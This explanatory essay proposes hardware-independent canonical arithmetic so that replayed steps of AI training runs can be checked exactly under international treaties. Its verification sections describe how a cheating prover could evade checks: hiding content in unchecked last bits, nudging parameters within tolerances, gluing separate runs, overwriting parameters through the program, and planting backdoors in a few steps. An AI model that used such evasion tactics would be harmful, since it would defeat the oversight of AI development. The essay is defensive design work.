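# Hardware-independent arithmetic as a treaty standard for verifying AI training

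## Why the same training step gives different bits on different chips

Canonical arithmetic is a published rule that fixes every result of a computation to the last bit, whatever hardware runs it. Ordinary arithmetic on computer chips has no such rule, so two chips can both comply with the accepted standards and still return slightly different answers to the same long sum. Most users never notice the difference, but it matters when one party wants to check another's computation by repeating it.

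States that agree to limit the training of AI models may want to check training runs by replay. One state, the prover, declares the model, the data and the number of steps in a run. Another state, the verifier, recomputes part of the run from a checkpoint and compares the outcome with the prover's record. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and of the optimizer's state (the running averages that steer the adjustment) at one point in training. The record can consist of hashes instead of the full outcome. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes, so the verifier can hash its own outcome and check whether the hashes match.

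Hashes match only if every bit is identical, and an honest replay on another maker's chip normally produces different bits. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B-Base on AMD and on NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), starting from identical parameters and using the same text in the same order. With each vendor's usual 4-bit software, the training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, differed between the two runs from the first step. Over 200 steps on educational web text, the median gap was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%, even though both runs had worked correctly.

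### Floating-point numbers and rounding

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, and its value is the signed significand times two to the power of the exponent. FP32, the 32-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The significand also has a leading 1 that isn't stored, which makes it 24 bits long. FP32 can therefore hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones from there to 2²⁵. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, also has eight exponent bits, but its significand has only eight bits including the leading 1, so it cannot hold odd numbers above 256.

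When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the chip has to round. Under the usual rule of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, it takes the nearer neighbour, and in a tie the one whose last significand bit is zero. Now add 16,777,216, 1 and 1 in FP32:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1: the first sum, 16,777,217, lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie goes to 16,777,216. The second addition meets the same fate. The result is 16,777,216.
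- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1): the bracket gives exactly 2, and 16,777,218 is representable. The result is 16,777,218.

Floating-point addition is not associative, even when none of the numbers are large. In *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, Warden adds 0.00000005 twice to 1 in FP32. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.00000012, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

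Each rounding introduces a small error. The computed sum of a and b equals (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most 2⁻²⁴ for FP32, or about six parts in a hundred million, and at most 2⁻⁸ for BF16. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling lists of a million 64-bit numbers changed their sums by a few parts in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Cancellation can make the relative error much larger, because subtraction removes the leading digits and leaves the rounding error behind. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example using decimal numbers with one significant digit, in which (7 + 4) − 5 gives 5, because 11 rounds to 10, while 7 + (4 − 5) gives 6.

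### Where a training step adds numbers

A reduction adds many numbers into one, and a training step contains many reductions. The dimensions of Open-1B illustrate the scale. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained this language model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 GPUs (*OPEN-1B*, 2026).

A training step begins with the forward pass, which runs a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the data by matrices of parameters. Every entry of a matrix product is a reduction, and in Open-1B most of these add 2,048 products. Normalization, which keeps the values in a sensible range, adds up the squares of each token's values. Attention, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, computes a weighted average, so it needs one sum for the weights and another for the weighted values. Fast attention software processes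 the earlier tokens in blocks and rescales its partial sums whenever a new block contains a higher score than any so far. The final bits therefore depend on where the blocks begin and the order in which the software processes them.

The training step then computes the loss. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary (128,256 entries in Open-1B). Making these probabilities sum to one requires a reduction over the whole vocabulary, and averaging the loss over the batch requires another.

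The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Working back through the layers, it computes two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, and one of the two sums contributions from every token in the batch. A batch in the main stage of Open-1B's training held 4,718,592 tokens, so each entry of a weight's gradient was a sum of about 4.7 million terms. Each of the 48 GPUs processed six portions of the batch in turn and held a partial sum, so the GPUs had to combine their partial sums over the network. Rhyner and colleagues point out that common communication libraries combine such sums in an order that depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the shape of the network.

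Last, the optimizer updates each parameter using its gradient and running averages of past gradients. It handles each parameter separately, with no long sums. But many recipes, including Open-1B's, first scale down the gradient if its length exceeds a limit. That length is the square root of the sum of squared gradient entries across all the model's parameters, so a changed bit anywhere in the gradient can affect every parameter in a single step.

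### Sources of difference

The most common cause is reduction order, the order and grouping in which a chip adds up a set of numbers. It depends on the number of cores, the width of the vector registers and the choice of algorithm, all of which vary from chip to chip. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same image-recognition models on the same inputs on 75 hardware configurations and got up to 26 different outputs. On GPUs, some of the variation came from software that times several algorithms before use and keeps the fastest. On a single NVIDIA P100, 33 repetitions gave four different outputs because the fastest algorithm was not always the same one.

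Atomic additions make the order in which terms are added vary even when the algorithm is fixed. Thousands of parallel threads each add a term to a shared total as soon as the term is ready, so the order depends on timing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times with one such operation as the only source of variation and got 1,000 different sets of parameters, though with similar losses.

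A third cause is the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once, whereas separate multiply and add instructions round twice. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 when fused, but 0 when the product is first rounded to 1.02. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, choose between the two forms depending on the chip.

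Subnormal numbers are closer to zero than a format's ordinary range allows, below about 10⁻³⁸ in FP32, and have fewer significant digits. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default, as Donaghy and colleagues note.

IEEE 754 requires correctly rounded results for the four basic operations and the square root, but only recommends them for functions such as the exponential, logarithm and sine. Each chipmaker's math library approximates these functions with its own formulas, so the last bit of a result can differ between chips. Training uses exponentials in attention, the loss and many activation functions.

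Chips can also differ in their matrix units, which multiply small matrices and do most of the arithmetic in training (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores, AMD matrix cores). The unit's accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, may keep more or fewer bits than FP32 and may round or cut off the rest. Makers leave much of this undocumented. The open specification for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 values share a scale, defines the mathematical value of a product but, according to Rhyner and colleagues, leaves the accumulator's precision, the rounding and the order of operations to the chipmaker.

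The other two causes, random number generation and data order, are unrelated to rounding. Training uses random numbers, at least to set the initial parameters, and Donaghy and colleagues observe that the same seed yields different numbers on a CPU, on NVIDIA's GPUs and on Apple's, because each platform has its own generator. The order of the data can also change, since conventional loading software divides the training text according to the number of chips, so a run on 64 chips may see different batches from a run on 48. Either cause makes two runs diverge immediately and widely.

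Software can control nearly everything on this list. A programmer can prescribe an order of additions, forbid atomic additions and fused instructions, set subnormals to zero everywhere, specify one formula for the exponential, and compute random numbers and batches from a position in a fixed sequence. But software can't change the rounding inside a matrix unit, which is built into the circuit. A common rule must therefore avoid the unit, restrict its inputs to numbers it can process without rounding, or describe its behaviour exactly. Avoiding the unit means giving up the fastest part of the chip, which causes most of the slowdown from canonical arithmetic.

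### How a last-bit difference grows

Errors in the last bit often grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice under fully deterministic settings, but before the second run they changed one parameter by the smallest amount that FP32 allows, a change comparable to moving −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%).

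The gap in accuracy then closed, and at the end of training the original scored 90.0% and the altered copy 90.12%. The models themselves still differed, however. Over repeated trials, changes of this size produced about as much variation between final models as fresh random initial parameters did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result for a somewhat larger change, multiplying one parameter by 1.001. After a long training, the altered and original models gave different answers on 5.14% of test cases, compared with 5.19% for two models with entirely different seeds. The change had much less effect in short trainings.

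Later work found limits to this. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness, disturbed networks at chosen moments in training and measured how far apart the copies ended up. Changing a single parameter at the start reliably sent the copies to different solutions, but the same change after as little as 0.5% of the training had a much weaker effect. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, as it would have if training behaved like chaotic weather. Summers and Dinneen had found that the effect declined more slowly, with nearly full variation even when the randomness began 50 passes into a run of 500. But they let the randomness continue to the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once. Two chips that round differently are closer to Summers and Dinneen's case, because the rounding introduces new differences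 at every operation.

These are mostly small models. The best evidence here for a large language model comes from Rhyner and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B-Base in ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic for 40 steps on one GPU and then continued from the checkpoint on four. The loss departed from that of an uninterrupted run at step 41, and the difference reached 4.2% within the experiment's 200 steps. A control that stopped and resumed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run bit for bit, so the checkpoint did not cause the difference.

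A verifier who replays a short segment from the prover's checkpoint starts with the same bits as the prover, so the deviation has only a few steps to grow. This helps if the two sides compare numbers within a tolerance, but not if they compare hashes, because a single differing bit makes the comparison fail.

### Three kinds of invariance

"Reproducible" can mean several things. In software documentation it often has the weakest meaning, run-to-run invariance, which means that a computation gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same settings. Layout invariance means that it gives the same bits however the work is divided among chips. Hardware invariance means that it gives the same bits on chips of different generations and makers.

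A system can have run-to-run invariance but still give different results when the number of GPUs changes. Rhyner and colleagues repeated training runs on two GPUs and got identical bits in both BF16 and MXFP4. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, the results differed from those on two. The change altered 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in MXFP4, the narrower format, as in BF16.

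Layout invariance does not guarantee hardware invariance either. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a small language model answered identical requests on two NVIDIA GPUs with the same architecture, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The output tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, even though the server software was batch-invariant, which means that an answer does not depend on how many other requests the chip processes alongside it. Batching is only one part of layout, however, and this was a finished model answering questions rather than a training run. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics study, provides clearer evidence for training. One of its runs moved from an NVIDIA A100 to an A10 and back, and resuming from a checkpoint was bit-exact except across those two chips. Even if software imposes one order of additions on every layout, chips from different makers will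 still produce different bits if their matrix units round differently.

Hardware invariance can also hold without layout invariance. A program may give the same bits on any single chip but different bits when eight chips share the work. This matters for treaties because a prover may train on thousands of chips while the verifier replays the training on a handful. The verifier then needs either a rule that guarantees the same bits for every layout, or a record of the prover's layout precise enough that the verifier can compute the same partial sums one after another on fewer chips.

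### Why parties with different chips would want one arithmetic

Without canonical arithmetic, a verifier who wants an exact match has to obtain the prover's model of chip and its software, or imitate that chip on other hardware. Either way, the verifier depends on a product that the prover chose and whose inner workings the maker may not disclose. If the verifier settles for an approximate match, the parties have to agree on how much deviation to allow, and a dishonest prover can try to keep its cheating within that margin. With canonical arithmetic, each side could replay the declared steps on trusted machines that it bought or built itself, then compare hashes. Two correct replays from the same checkpoint, data and instructions would always match. A mismatch would point to a false declaration, a hardware fault or a program that departs from the rule, and a neutral third party could repeat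 the step on another make of chip to help find out which. Training would be slower, since the prover has to follow the rule throughout the original run, before anyone decides which steps to check.

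## What a treaty verifier gains from an exact match

Proposals for checking AI training by replay mostly accept that the replay won't match exactly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described the system that later proposals draw on. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip would log a hash of the model parameters in the chip's memory. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the owner for the training transcript behind each hash: the data in order, the settings, the random seed and the intermediate checkpoints.

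The inspectors then need to know whether the transcript is true. Shavit gives four reasons why they can't simply repeat the whole run. The owner will not want to hand over its data and parameters, the repetition would cost as much as the original, hardware noise would make the two drift apart, and a prover might construct a second, false transcript that ends in the same parameters. So Shavit turns to Proof of Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_{i+k}, that lie k steps apart. It retrains from W_i on the declared data, obtains its own version W′_{i+k}, and accepts the segment if

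‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖₂ < ε,

where the left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The tolerance ε depends on the hardware noise and on k. Later papers found forged transcripts that pass the original test, and Shavit left a reliable protocol as an open problem.

A protocol that solves that problem must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁ and finish within time J. It must also prevent any forger with less than F computing time from getting a substantially different transcript accepted with probability above 1 − δ₂. Exact arithmetic lowers δ₁, because noise can no longer push an honest replay past the tolerance ε. It also prevents a forger from hiding changes within that tolerance. But F depends on more than rounding, since some forgeries replay perfectly.

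### How later proposals treat nondeterminism

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, each meant to work without the others: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Replay belongs mainly with the sensors. They indicate how much computing a data center did, and replay tests whether the declared work accounts for it. For training, Baker, Kulp and colleagues present two options without choosing between them. The parties can eliminate each source of variation, possibly at significant cost, or model it statistically, as long as honest variation does not hide the signs of cheating.

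Their fullest treatment concerns inference, the running of a finished model. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition and a remedy for each:

| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program draws random numbers | Record the seeds and share them |
| Some models route an input to different sub-networks depending on what else is in the batch | Replay whole batches |
| Floating-point sums depend on their order | Use integers of one agreed precision, or fully deterministic infrastructure |
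| Integer sums that stick at the largest allowed value also depend on order | Let the numbers wrap around instead |
| Prover and verifier round divisions differently | Use the same rounding procedures |
| Hardware makes errors | Repeat computations with large discrepancies, monitor hardware health, use error-correcting memory |

These remedies also matter for some training. In reinforcement learning, a model often learns from text it has just generated, so a verifier has to also replay inference to confirm where that text came from.

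In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also propose re-running parts of declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust. Their executive summary calls such a data center "a tall order" and does not discuss rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), also from MIRI, makes the most direct case for exactness, though it covers only inference. It assumes an agreement between rivals who would cheat if they could go unnoticed. This assumption comes from the verification literature, including *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

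No published text appears to propose a common arithmetic as a treaty obligation. Neither Shavit nor Baker and colleagues specify which arithmetic the parties should use in training. The closest is the table's advice to use the same rounding procedures, which Baker and colleagues expect to require only minor edits to the few library functions that divide. Cankaya mentions that a prover might be "obligated to use" software whose rounding changes with some property that matters to the agreement, such as the batch size, so that the output bits reveal that property. Arithmetic with layout and hardware invariance serves nearly the opposite purpose. It removes such traces, so a match would not show which chips the prover used, or how many.

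*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on hardware guarantees for AI chips, applies a similar idea to security processors. Two rival blocs would each build a processor to the same specification, and the device containing both could lock down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then trust the pair without trusting the processor the other bloc built. Canonical arithmetic would extend this arrangement from a small security chip to the training computation itself, which is far larger and has to run fast.

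### Thresholds and false alarms

The case for an exact match rests on three claims: the parties do not have to agree on a threshold, they have no statistics to argue over when a check fails, and the prover cannot vary the last bits of a result without explanation.

A tolerance has to exceed the difference in results that the two sides' chips produce when nobody cheats. Someone has to measure that difference for each kind of model and each pair of chips, and measure it again when new chips arrive. The prover and verifier also have opposing interests in setting the tolerance, because a looser one favors the prover. Approximate comparison may still be enough to catch gross violations. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments by Choi and colleagues in which random hardware variation was small next to the signs of cheating. However, because that evidence concerns random variation, it is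 weaker evidence about the systematic difference between two makes of chip.

Repeated checks make a tolerance harder to set. If an honest segment fails the test 1% of the time, an honest prover has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 checks, so the verifier would raise at least one false alarm against about 95% of honest provers. To reduce that share from 95% to 5%, the tolerance must be loose enough that an honest segment fails no more than about once in 5,850 checks. The parties would need to understand the rare extremes of hardware noise as well as its usual size, and a prover who fails could always argue that they had misjudged those extremes.

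Exact comparison removes the threshold on distance, but the parties still have to decide how many mismatches they will tolerate.

### Honest mismatches from hardware faults

A cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect can flip a bit. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of soft errors in memory, which are errors that leave the hardware undamaged. One study found up to roughly one error per billion device-hours, and the other found up to roughly thirty. Open-1B's training took 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, so even at the higher rate the chance of such an error is about one in a thousand. A run on 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours, and the same rates give 0.24 to 7 errors. These figures leave out faults in the arithmetic units, so there could be more honest mismatches.

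A fault in the verifier's machine does little harm, because a second replay will match the prover's record. A fault in the prover's machine is harder to resolve, because it leaves one step in the record that no correct machine can reproduce. Every replay of that step, on anyone's chips, will differ from the record in the same way. Later steps still match, because each replay starts from the prover's recorded state, including the error. The verifier cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether the machine failed or the prover falsified that one step on purpose. The size and pattern of the difference might help, but an error early in a step can spread to every parameter before the step ends, and the two sides would again have to weigh evidence.

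A prover can repeat steps before declaring them, to look for its own faults. Engineering problems broke Donaghy and colleagues' run into seven segments, each restarted from the latest checkpoint. They compared hashes for the steps that an earlier segment had already covered, which gave them a partial check. To be sure of finding every fault, though, a prover would have to do the whole run twice.

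An agreement therefore needs a procedure for isolated mismatches. It can't simply excuse them, because a prover allowed to blame cosmic rays for three steps could use those steps however it liked. Baker and colleagues suggest an escalating response to ambiguous findings in general. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission like those in arms control, then investigates the suspect area with more samples, and after that may seek more intrusive access or a pause in the prover's computing. More samples are informative because accidental faults are rare and scattered. If seven faulty steps were randomly distributed in a run as long as Open-1B's, the chance that 300 replays would hit two of them is about 1 in 3,500. Two mismatches would point strongly to something other than stray bit flips, though a defective chip that repeats the same mistake could also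 produce them.

The claim that a mismatch leaves no statistical dispute is therefore nearly right when cheating is widespread. When only a single step is bad, the parties argue about why the numbers differ instead of whether they are close enough.

### Freedom in the last bits

According to Cankaya, a prover could use bits that nobody can check to hide messages in a model's outputs, alter the software without reporting it, or process extra inputs alongside the declared ones. Statistical checks can limit this hidden capacity but cannot eliminate it. In training, if a verifier accepted either value of the last bit in each of Open-1B's 1.6 billion parameters, every checkpoint could carry about 200 megabytes of arbitrary content.

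Small deviations can also add up. Each tolerance check starts from the prover's own checkpoint, so it misses any deviation already in that checkpoint. Open-1B's published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, which divides the run into 810 segments. A prover who nudged the parameters by just under ε in the same direction in every segment could move them by about 810 ε in total while passing every check, ignoring how later training damps or amplifies the nudges. Exact comparison would catch the nudge in the first segment that the verifier replayed.

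An exact match removes the prover's freedom only over the arithmetic. The prover still chooses the seed, the data, their order and the program, and can try many combinations in private before declaring one. Shavit proposes that the prover commit to the data and settings at the start of training and derive the initial parameters from a short seed through a known generator. Baker and colleagues also propose making the order of the data verifiably random. For training in which the model generates its own data along the way, Shavit sees no obvious way to make the early commitment, and Baker and colleagues call a random data order incompatible.

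### How many steps the verifier has to replay

If a fraction p of the steps is false and the verifier replays k steps chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one false step is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a fraction p of the training steps are false, replaying one step chosen at random misses them with probability 1 − p, and k independent replays all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. Cankaya uses this formula for samples of inference, and Aarne and Petrie use it for the inspection of finished devices. It assumes that the prover commits to a hash for every step before learning which steps the verifier will choose, and that replaying a false step always exposes it. An exact comparison meets the second assumption whenever the declared instructions give a different result from the one the prover committed to.

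Open-1B's training had 80,957 steps. If 1% of them were false, a verifier who replayed 300 steps chosen at random and checked for exact matches would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false step. The replays would cover 0.37% of the run and, at the main stage's median of 28 seconds a step, would take the original 48 GPUs two hours and twenty minutes. With the same sample, a tolerance test that recognised only half of the false steps would have a 78% chance of finding one.

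The formula does not include the total number of steps, so 300 replays give the same 95% chance of detection for a run a thousand times longer. The number of replays needed, k, depends on the fraction of misreported steps, p, and is about 3/p for 95% confidence. Cankaya's example for inference uses 3,200 sampled sequences to detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability.

Sampling is very unlikely to find a single false step. If one of a run's 80,957 steps is false, replaying 300 of them finds it with a probability of about 0.4%. With ten false steps, the probability of finding at least one is 3.6%. To find a single false step with 95% probability, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run.

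A single training step can be enough for a serious deception. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which a prover presents pieces of different training runs as one continuous run. Every step replays correctly except at the joins, where the whole model can change. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. That much data might fit into a handful of steps. Baker and colleagues recommend checking for glued runs with tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment, such as confirming that the parameters never change abruptly. A small backdoor would probably not show up in such a test.

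Donaghy and colleagues instead aim to have many volunteers replay the whole run, each certifying a few steps. They describe the final hash as definitive proof that the model was trained as declared, but the hash supports that claim only once someone has replayed all the steps behind it. Open-1B's data and checkpoints are public, so anyone can take part. States that keep their models secret cannot recruit volunteers and would have to pay for the full replay themselves.

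Exact arithmetic also lets the verifier check a step in the middle of a segment without requiring the prover to store every state. A saved state for Open-1B, with 16-bit parameters and two 32-bit optimizer averages for each, takes about 16 gigabytes, and saving all 80,957 states would take 1.3 petabytes. The prover can instead keep every hundredth state and a hash of each one in between. When the verifier chooses a step, the prover recomputes the state before it from the last checkpoint. The verifier hashes that state, compares the result with the recorded hash, and replays only the chosen step. If the recomputed state differed from the original by even one bit, the hashes would not match.

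### What a match does not show

Baker and colleagues divide the proof of a declared run into faithfulness (the declared program produces the declared result) and uniqueness (the prover could not feasibly have made the declaration without doing the work as declared). An exact match establishes faithfulness for the replayed steps, but not uniqueness. Baker and colleagues describe one attack in which the supposed training program overwrites the parameters with precomputed values hidden in the data. Any chip that follows canonical arithmetic will reproduce that result to the last bit, so the verifier also has to examine the program, for example to confirm that it has the structure of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters along the gradient).

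A match also does not show that no undeclared run took place. The prover may have trained another model on the same chips at another time, or on chips the verifier does not know about. Shavit's chip inspections address this problem. Shavit estimates that by examining about 232,000 of 10 million chips a year, inspectors could detect a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes a reliable register of chips and working firmware on each of them. Some rules need only this kind of inspection. For example, Baker and colleagues note that a simple cap on how much computing power a state owns requires no replay.

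Replay can help indirectly through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center lists what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and both sides check that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. But an exact match confirms only the result of a computation, not how long it took. Suppose a declared job takes 100 days with publicly known software, but the prover's private software produces the same bits in 50. The prover can declare 100 days and train something else in the other 50. To counter this, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume well-optimized software when converting chip-hours into work. Canonical arithmetic makes that assumption harder to get right, because it runs several times slower than ordinary training in Open-1B's case and may leave much room for private improvements.

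A match ties a model to the data and program the prover declared, but somebody still has to judge whether the parties permit them. Similarly, Donaghy and colleagues point out that an audit doesn't remove bias, although it identifies which data could have caused it. A prover can also disguise the purpose of data. Baker and colleagues mention obfuscated biological sequences, which would hash and replay like any other text.

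Finally, whoever runs the replay needs the checkpoint, the data and the program, which may be among the prover's most valuable secrets. A hash reveals almost nothing, but the verifier cannot recompute a training step from one. Shavit proposes running the replay in a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover first hands over hashes of the whole transcript. Later it brings the files into the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports only whether the checks passed. Shavit warns that keeping such a cluster compatible with the prover's training may be quite difficult. Canonical arithmetic would make this easier, because the parties could build the cluster from whichever chips both are most willing to trust.

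## Reproducible BLAS: sums that do not depend on order

Most of the long sums in a training step run inside a small set of standard library routines. Numerical analysts have known for more than a decade how to make such sums independent of order. The Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, or BLAS, are the standard interface for operations on vectors and matrices. According to *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues, 2016), the first set appeared in 1979 and covered vector operations such as the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Matrix-vector products followed in 1988 and matrix-matrix products in 1990. Intel, NVIDIA and others supply versions tuned for their own chips. The interface defines what each routine computes, but whoever writes the routine chooses the order of the additions.

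When scientists move a supercomputer simulation from 72 processors to 648, it groups its partial sums differently, so its results change in the last bits. Hallberg and Adcroft (2014) explain in *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum* that in models of the ocean or the atmosphere, such a change can quickly grow until local values differ completely. A programmer then can't tell whether a new result comes from rounding or from a bug in the parallel code. *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, 2020) adds a case closer to a treaty, in which a contract requires several parties to agree on a result, such as a simulation of how a proposed building would withstand an earthquake.

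One remedy is to prescribe the order of additions, but Iakymchuk and colleagues object that a prescribed order is not portable or does not scale well to many cores. The alternative is to add the numbers so that the order does not affect the result.

### Binned summation

Imagine a column of binary numbers written one below another with their points aligned. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes cutting such a column into vertical slices. If a slice is narrow enough, a single floating-point number can hold its sum without rounding, and an exact sum is the same in any order. ReproBLAS, a library of reproducible BLAS routines, builds on this idea. Ahrens and colleagues set out the method as follows:

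1. **Fix the bins.** Divide the range of exponents into bins before looking at any data. FP32 has 21 bins, each 13 binary places wide. The 64-bit format has 52 bins of 40 places.
2. **Split each number.** Round the number to the nearest multiple of the highest bin's smallest unit. The result is the number's slice in that bin. Subtract it and split the remainder in the same way in the next bin down.
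3. **Add within bins.** Add each slice to its bin's running total. An FP32 total has enough spare bits to take 512 slices without rounding.
4. **Carry.** Before a total can fill up, move a fixed amount out of it and record the move in a counter that belongs to the same bin. With the counters, an FP32 accumulator can take 2³³ numbers, about 8.6 billion. Open-1B's gradient sums, with 4.7 million terms, are far below that limit.
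5. **Round at the end.** Combine the totals and counters in a prescribed order to get one floating-point number. This step does round, but the bins hold the same values whatever order the numbers arrived in, so the result is the same too.

To save memory, the accumulator keeps only the highest bins needed for the data, three by default. Each bin stores a total and a counter, so three bins take six words of memory. When a number is too large for the current bins, the accumulator opens a higher bin and discards the lowest. The final bins depend on the size of the largest number, not on when it arrived. A single bin would not be accurate enough. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018), which applies the method to sums in databases, describes a case in which one bin preserves only one significant bit.

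Suppose a machine keeps four significant decimal digits and has to add 4,876, −4,876 and 43.21. If it adds them in that order, the large numbers cancel and the result is 43.21. If it starts with 43.21 + 4,876, it has to round 4,919.21 to 4,919, and subtracting 4,876 leaves 43.

The machine now has bins with units of 100, 1 and 0.01, and it keeps the highest two it needs. It splits 4,876 into 4,900 and −24, and 43.21 into 43 and 0.21.

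| Order | Number added | Total in bin of 100s | Total in bin of 1s | Total in bin of 0.01s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers first | 4,876 | 4,900 | −24 | not kept |
| | −4,876 | 0 | 0 | not kept |
| | 43.21 | 0 | 43 | not kept |
| Small number first | 43.21 | not yet open | 43 | 0.21 |
| | 4,876 | 4,900 | 19 | discarded |
| | −4,876 | 0 | 43 | discarded |

Both orders give 43.

The splitting needs no special hardware. If the machine starts the total for the bin of 100s at 500,000 instead of zero, its rounding splits each number at the hundreds place. Adding 4,876 gives 504,876, which rounds to 504,900. Subtracting the old total leaves the slice, 4,900, and subtracting the slice from 4,876 leaves the remainder, −24.

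However, ties can make a slice depend on what the machine added before. Adding 50 to 500,000 gives a number halfway between 500,000 and 500,100, which the usual rule rounds to 500,000 because its fourth digit is even. Adding 50 to 500,100 gives 500,200 under the same rule. The slice is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. Ahrens and colleagues prevent this by setting the last bit of each number to 1 before adding it, which makes an exact tie impossible.

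### Reproducible and correctly rounded results

The example's answer of 43 is reproducible, but the exact sum is 43.21, which the machine could have represented. A correctly rounded result is the floating-point number nearest to the exact sum. Binned summation does not guarantee that, although with the default settings it usually comes closer than ordinary addition. For n 64-bit numbers x₁, …, xₙ with exact sum T, Ahrens and colleagues show that the error is below about

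n · 2⁻⁸⁰ · max|xᵢ| + 7 · 2⁻⁵³ · |T|,

while the corresponding bound for ordinary addition can be as large as n² · 2⁻⁵³ · max|xᵢ|.

A correctly rounded sum is easier for parties to standardise than a binned sum because it depends only on the input numbers, the output format and the rounding rule. Two engineers who have never exchanged code can each write a correct program and get the same result to the last bit. A binned sum also depends on the width of the bins, the number of bins kept, the treatment of ties and the order of the final additions, so a common standard would have to fix all of these. A weaker accuracy guarantee would not ensure identical results. Riedy (2020), in *Potential Directions for Moving IEEE 754 Forward*, warns against "faithful" rounding, which allows either of the two floating-point numbers around the exact result, because implementations may choose different ones.

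The simplest way to round correctly is the long accumulator, proposed by the mathematician Ulrich Kulisch. It is a fixed-point register with a place for every bit that a product of two floating-point numbers could contain. The machine adds each product at its proper position, as if adding very long integers, and rounds once at the end. For 64-bit inputs, which have exponents from −1,022 to 1,023 and 53-bit significands, the products span 2 × (1,022 + 1,023 + 53) = 4,196 binary places. Kulisch's register has 4,288 bits, which leaves 92 for carries. The same formula gives 554 places for FP32.

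ExBLAS, a library by Collange, Defour, Graillat and Iakymchuk, is designed to use the long accumulator as little as possible. It relies on a short sequence of ordinary additions and subtractions that recovers the exact rounding error of a sum. For 16,777,216 + 1 in FP32, the sequence returns the 1 lost in rounding as a separate number. ExBLAS keeps a short list of floating-point numbers in the chip's registers. It adds each new term to the first number on the list, adds the rounding error to the second, and so on. Any error left after the last number goes into the long accumulator. At the end, ExBLAS adds the numbers on the list to the long accumulator too, and rounds once. The paper *ExBLAS* reports that the library's results are correctly rounded for every routine except the triangular solver.

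### Why matrix products cost more than long sums

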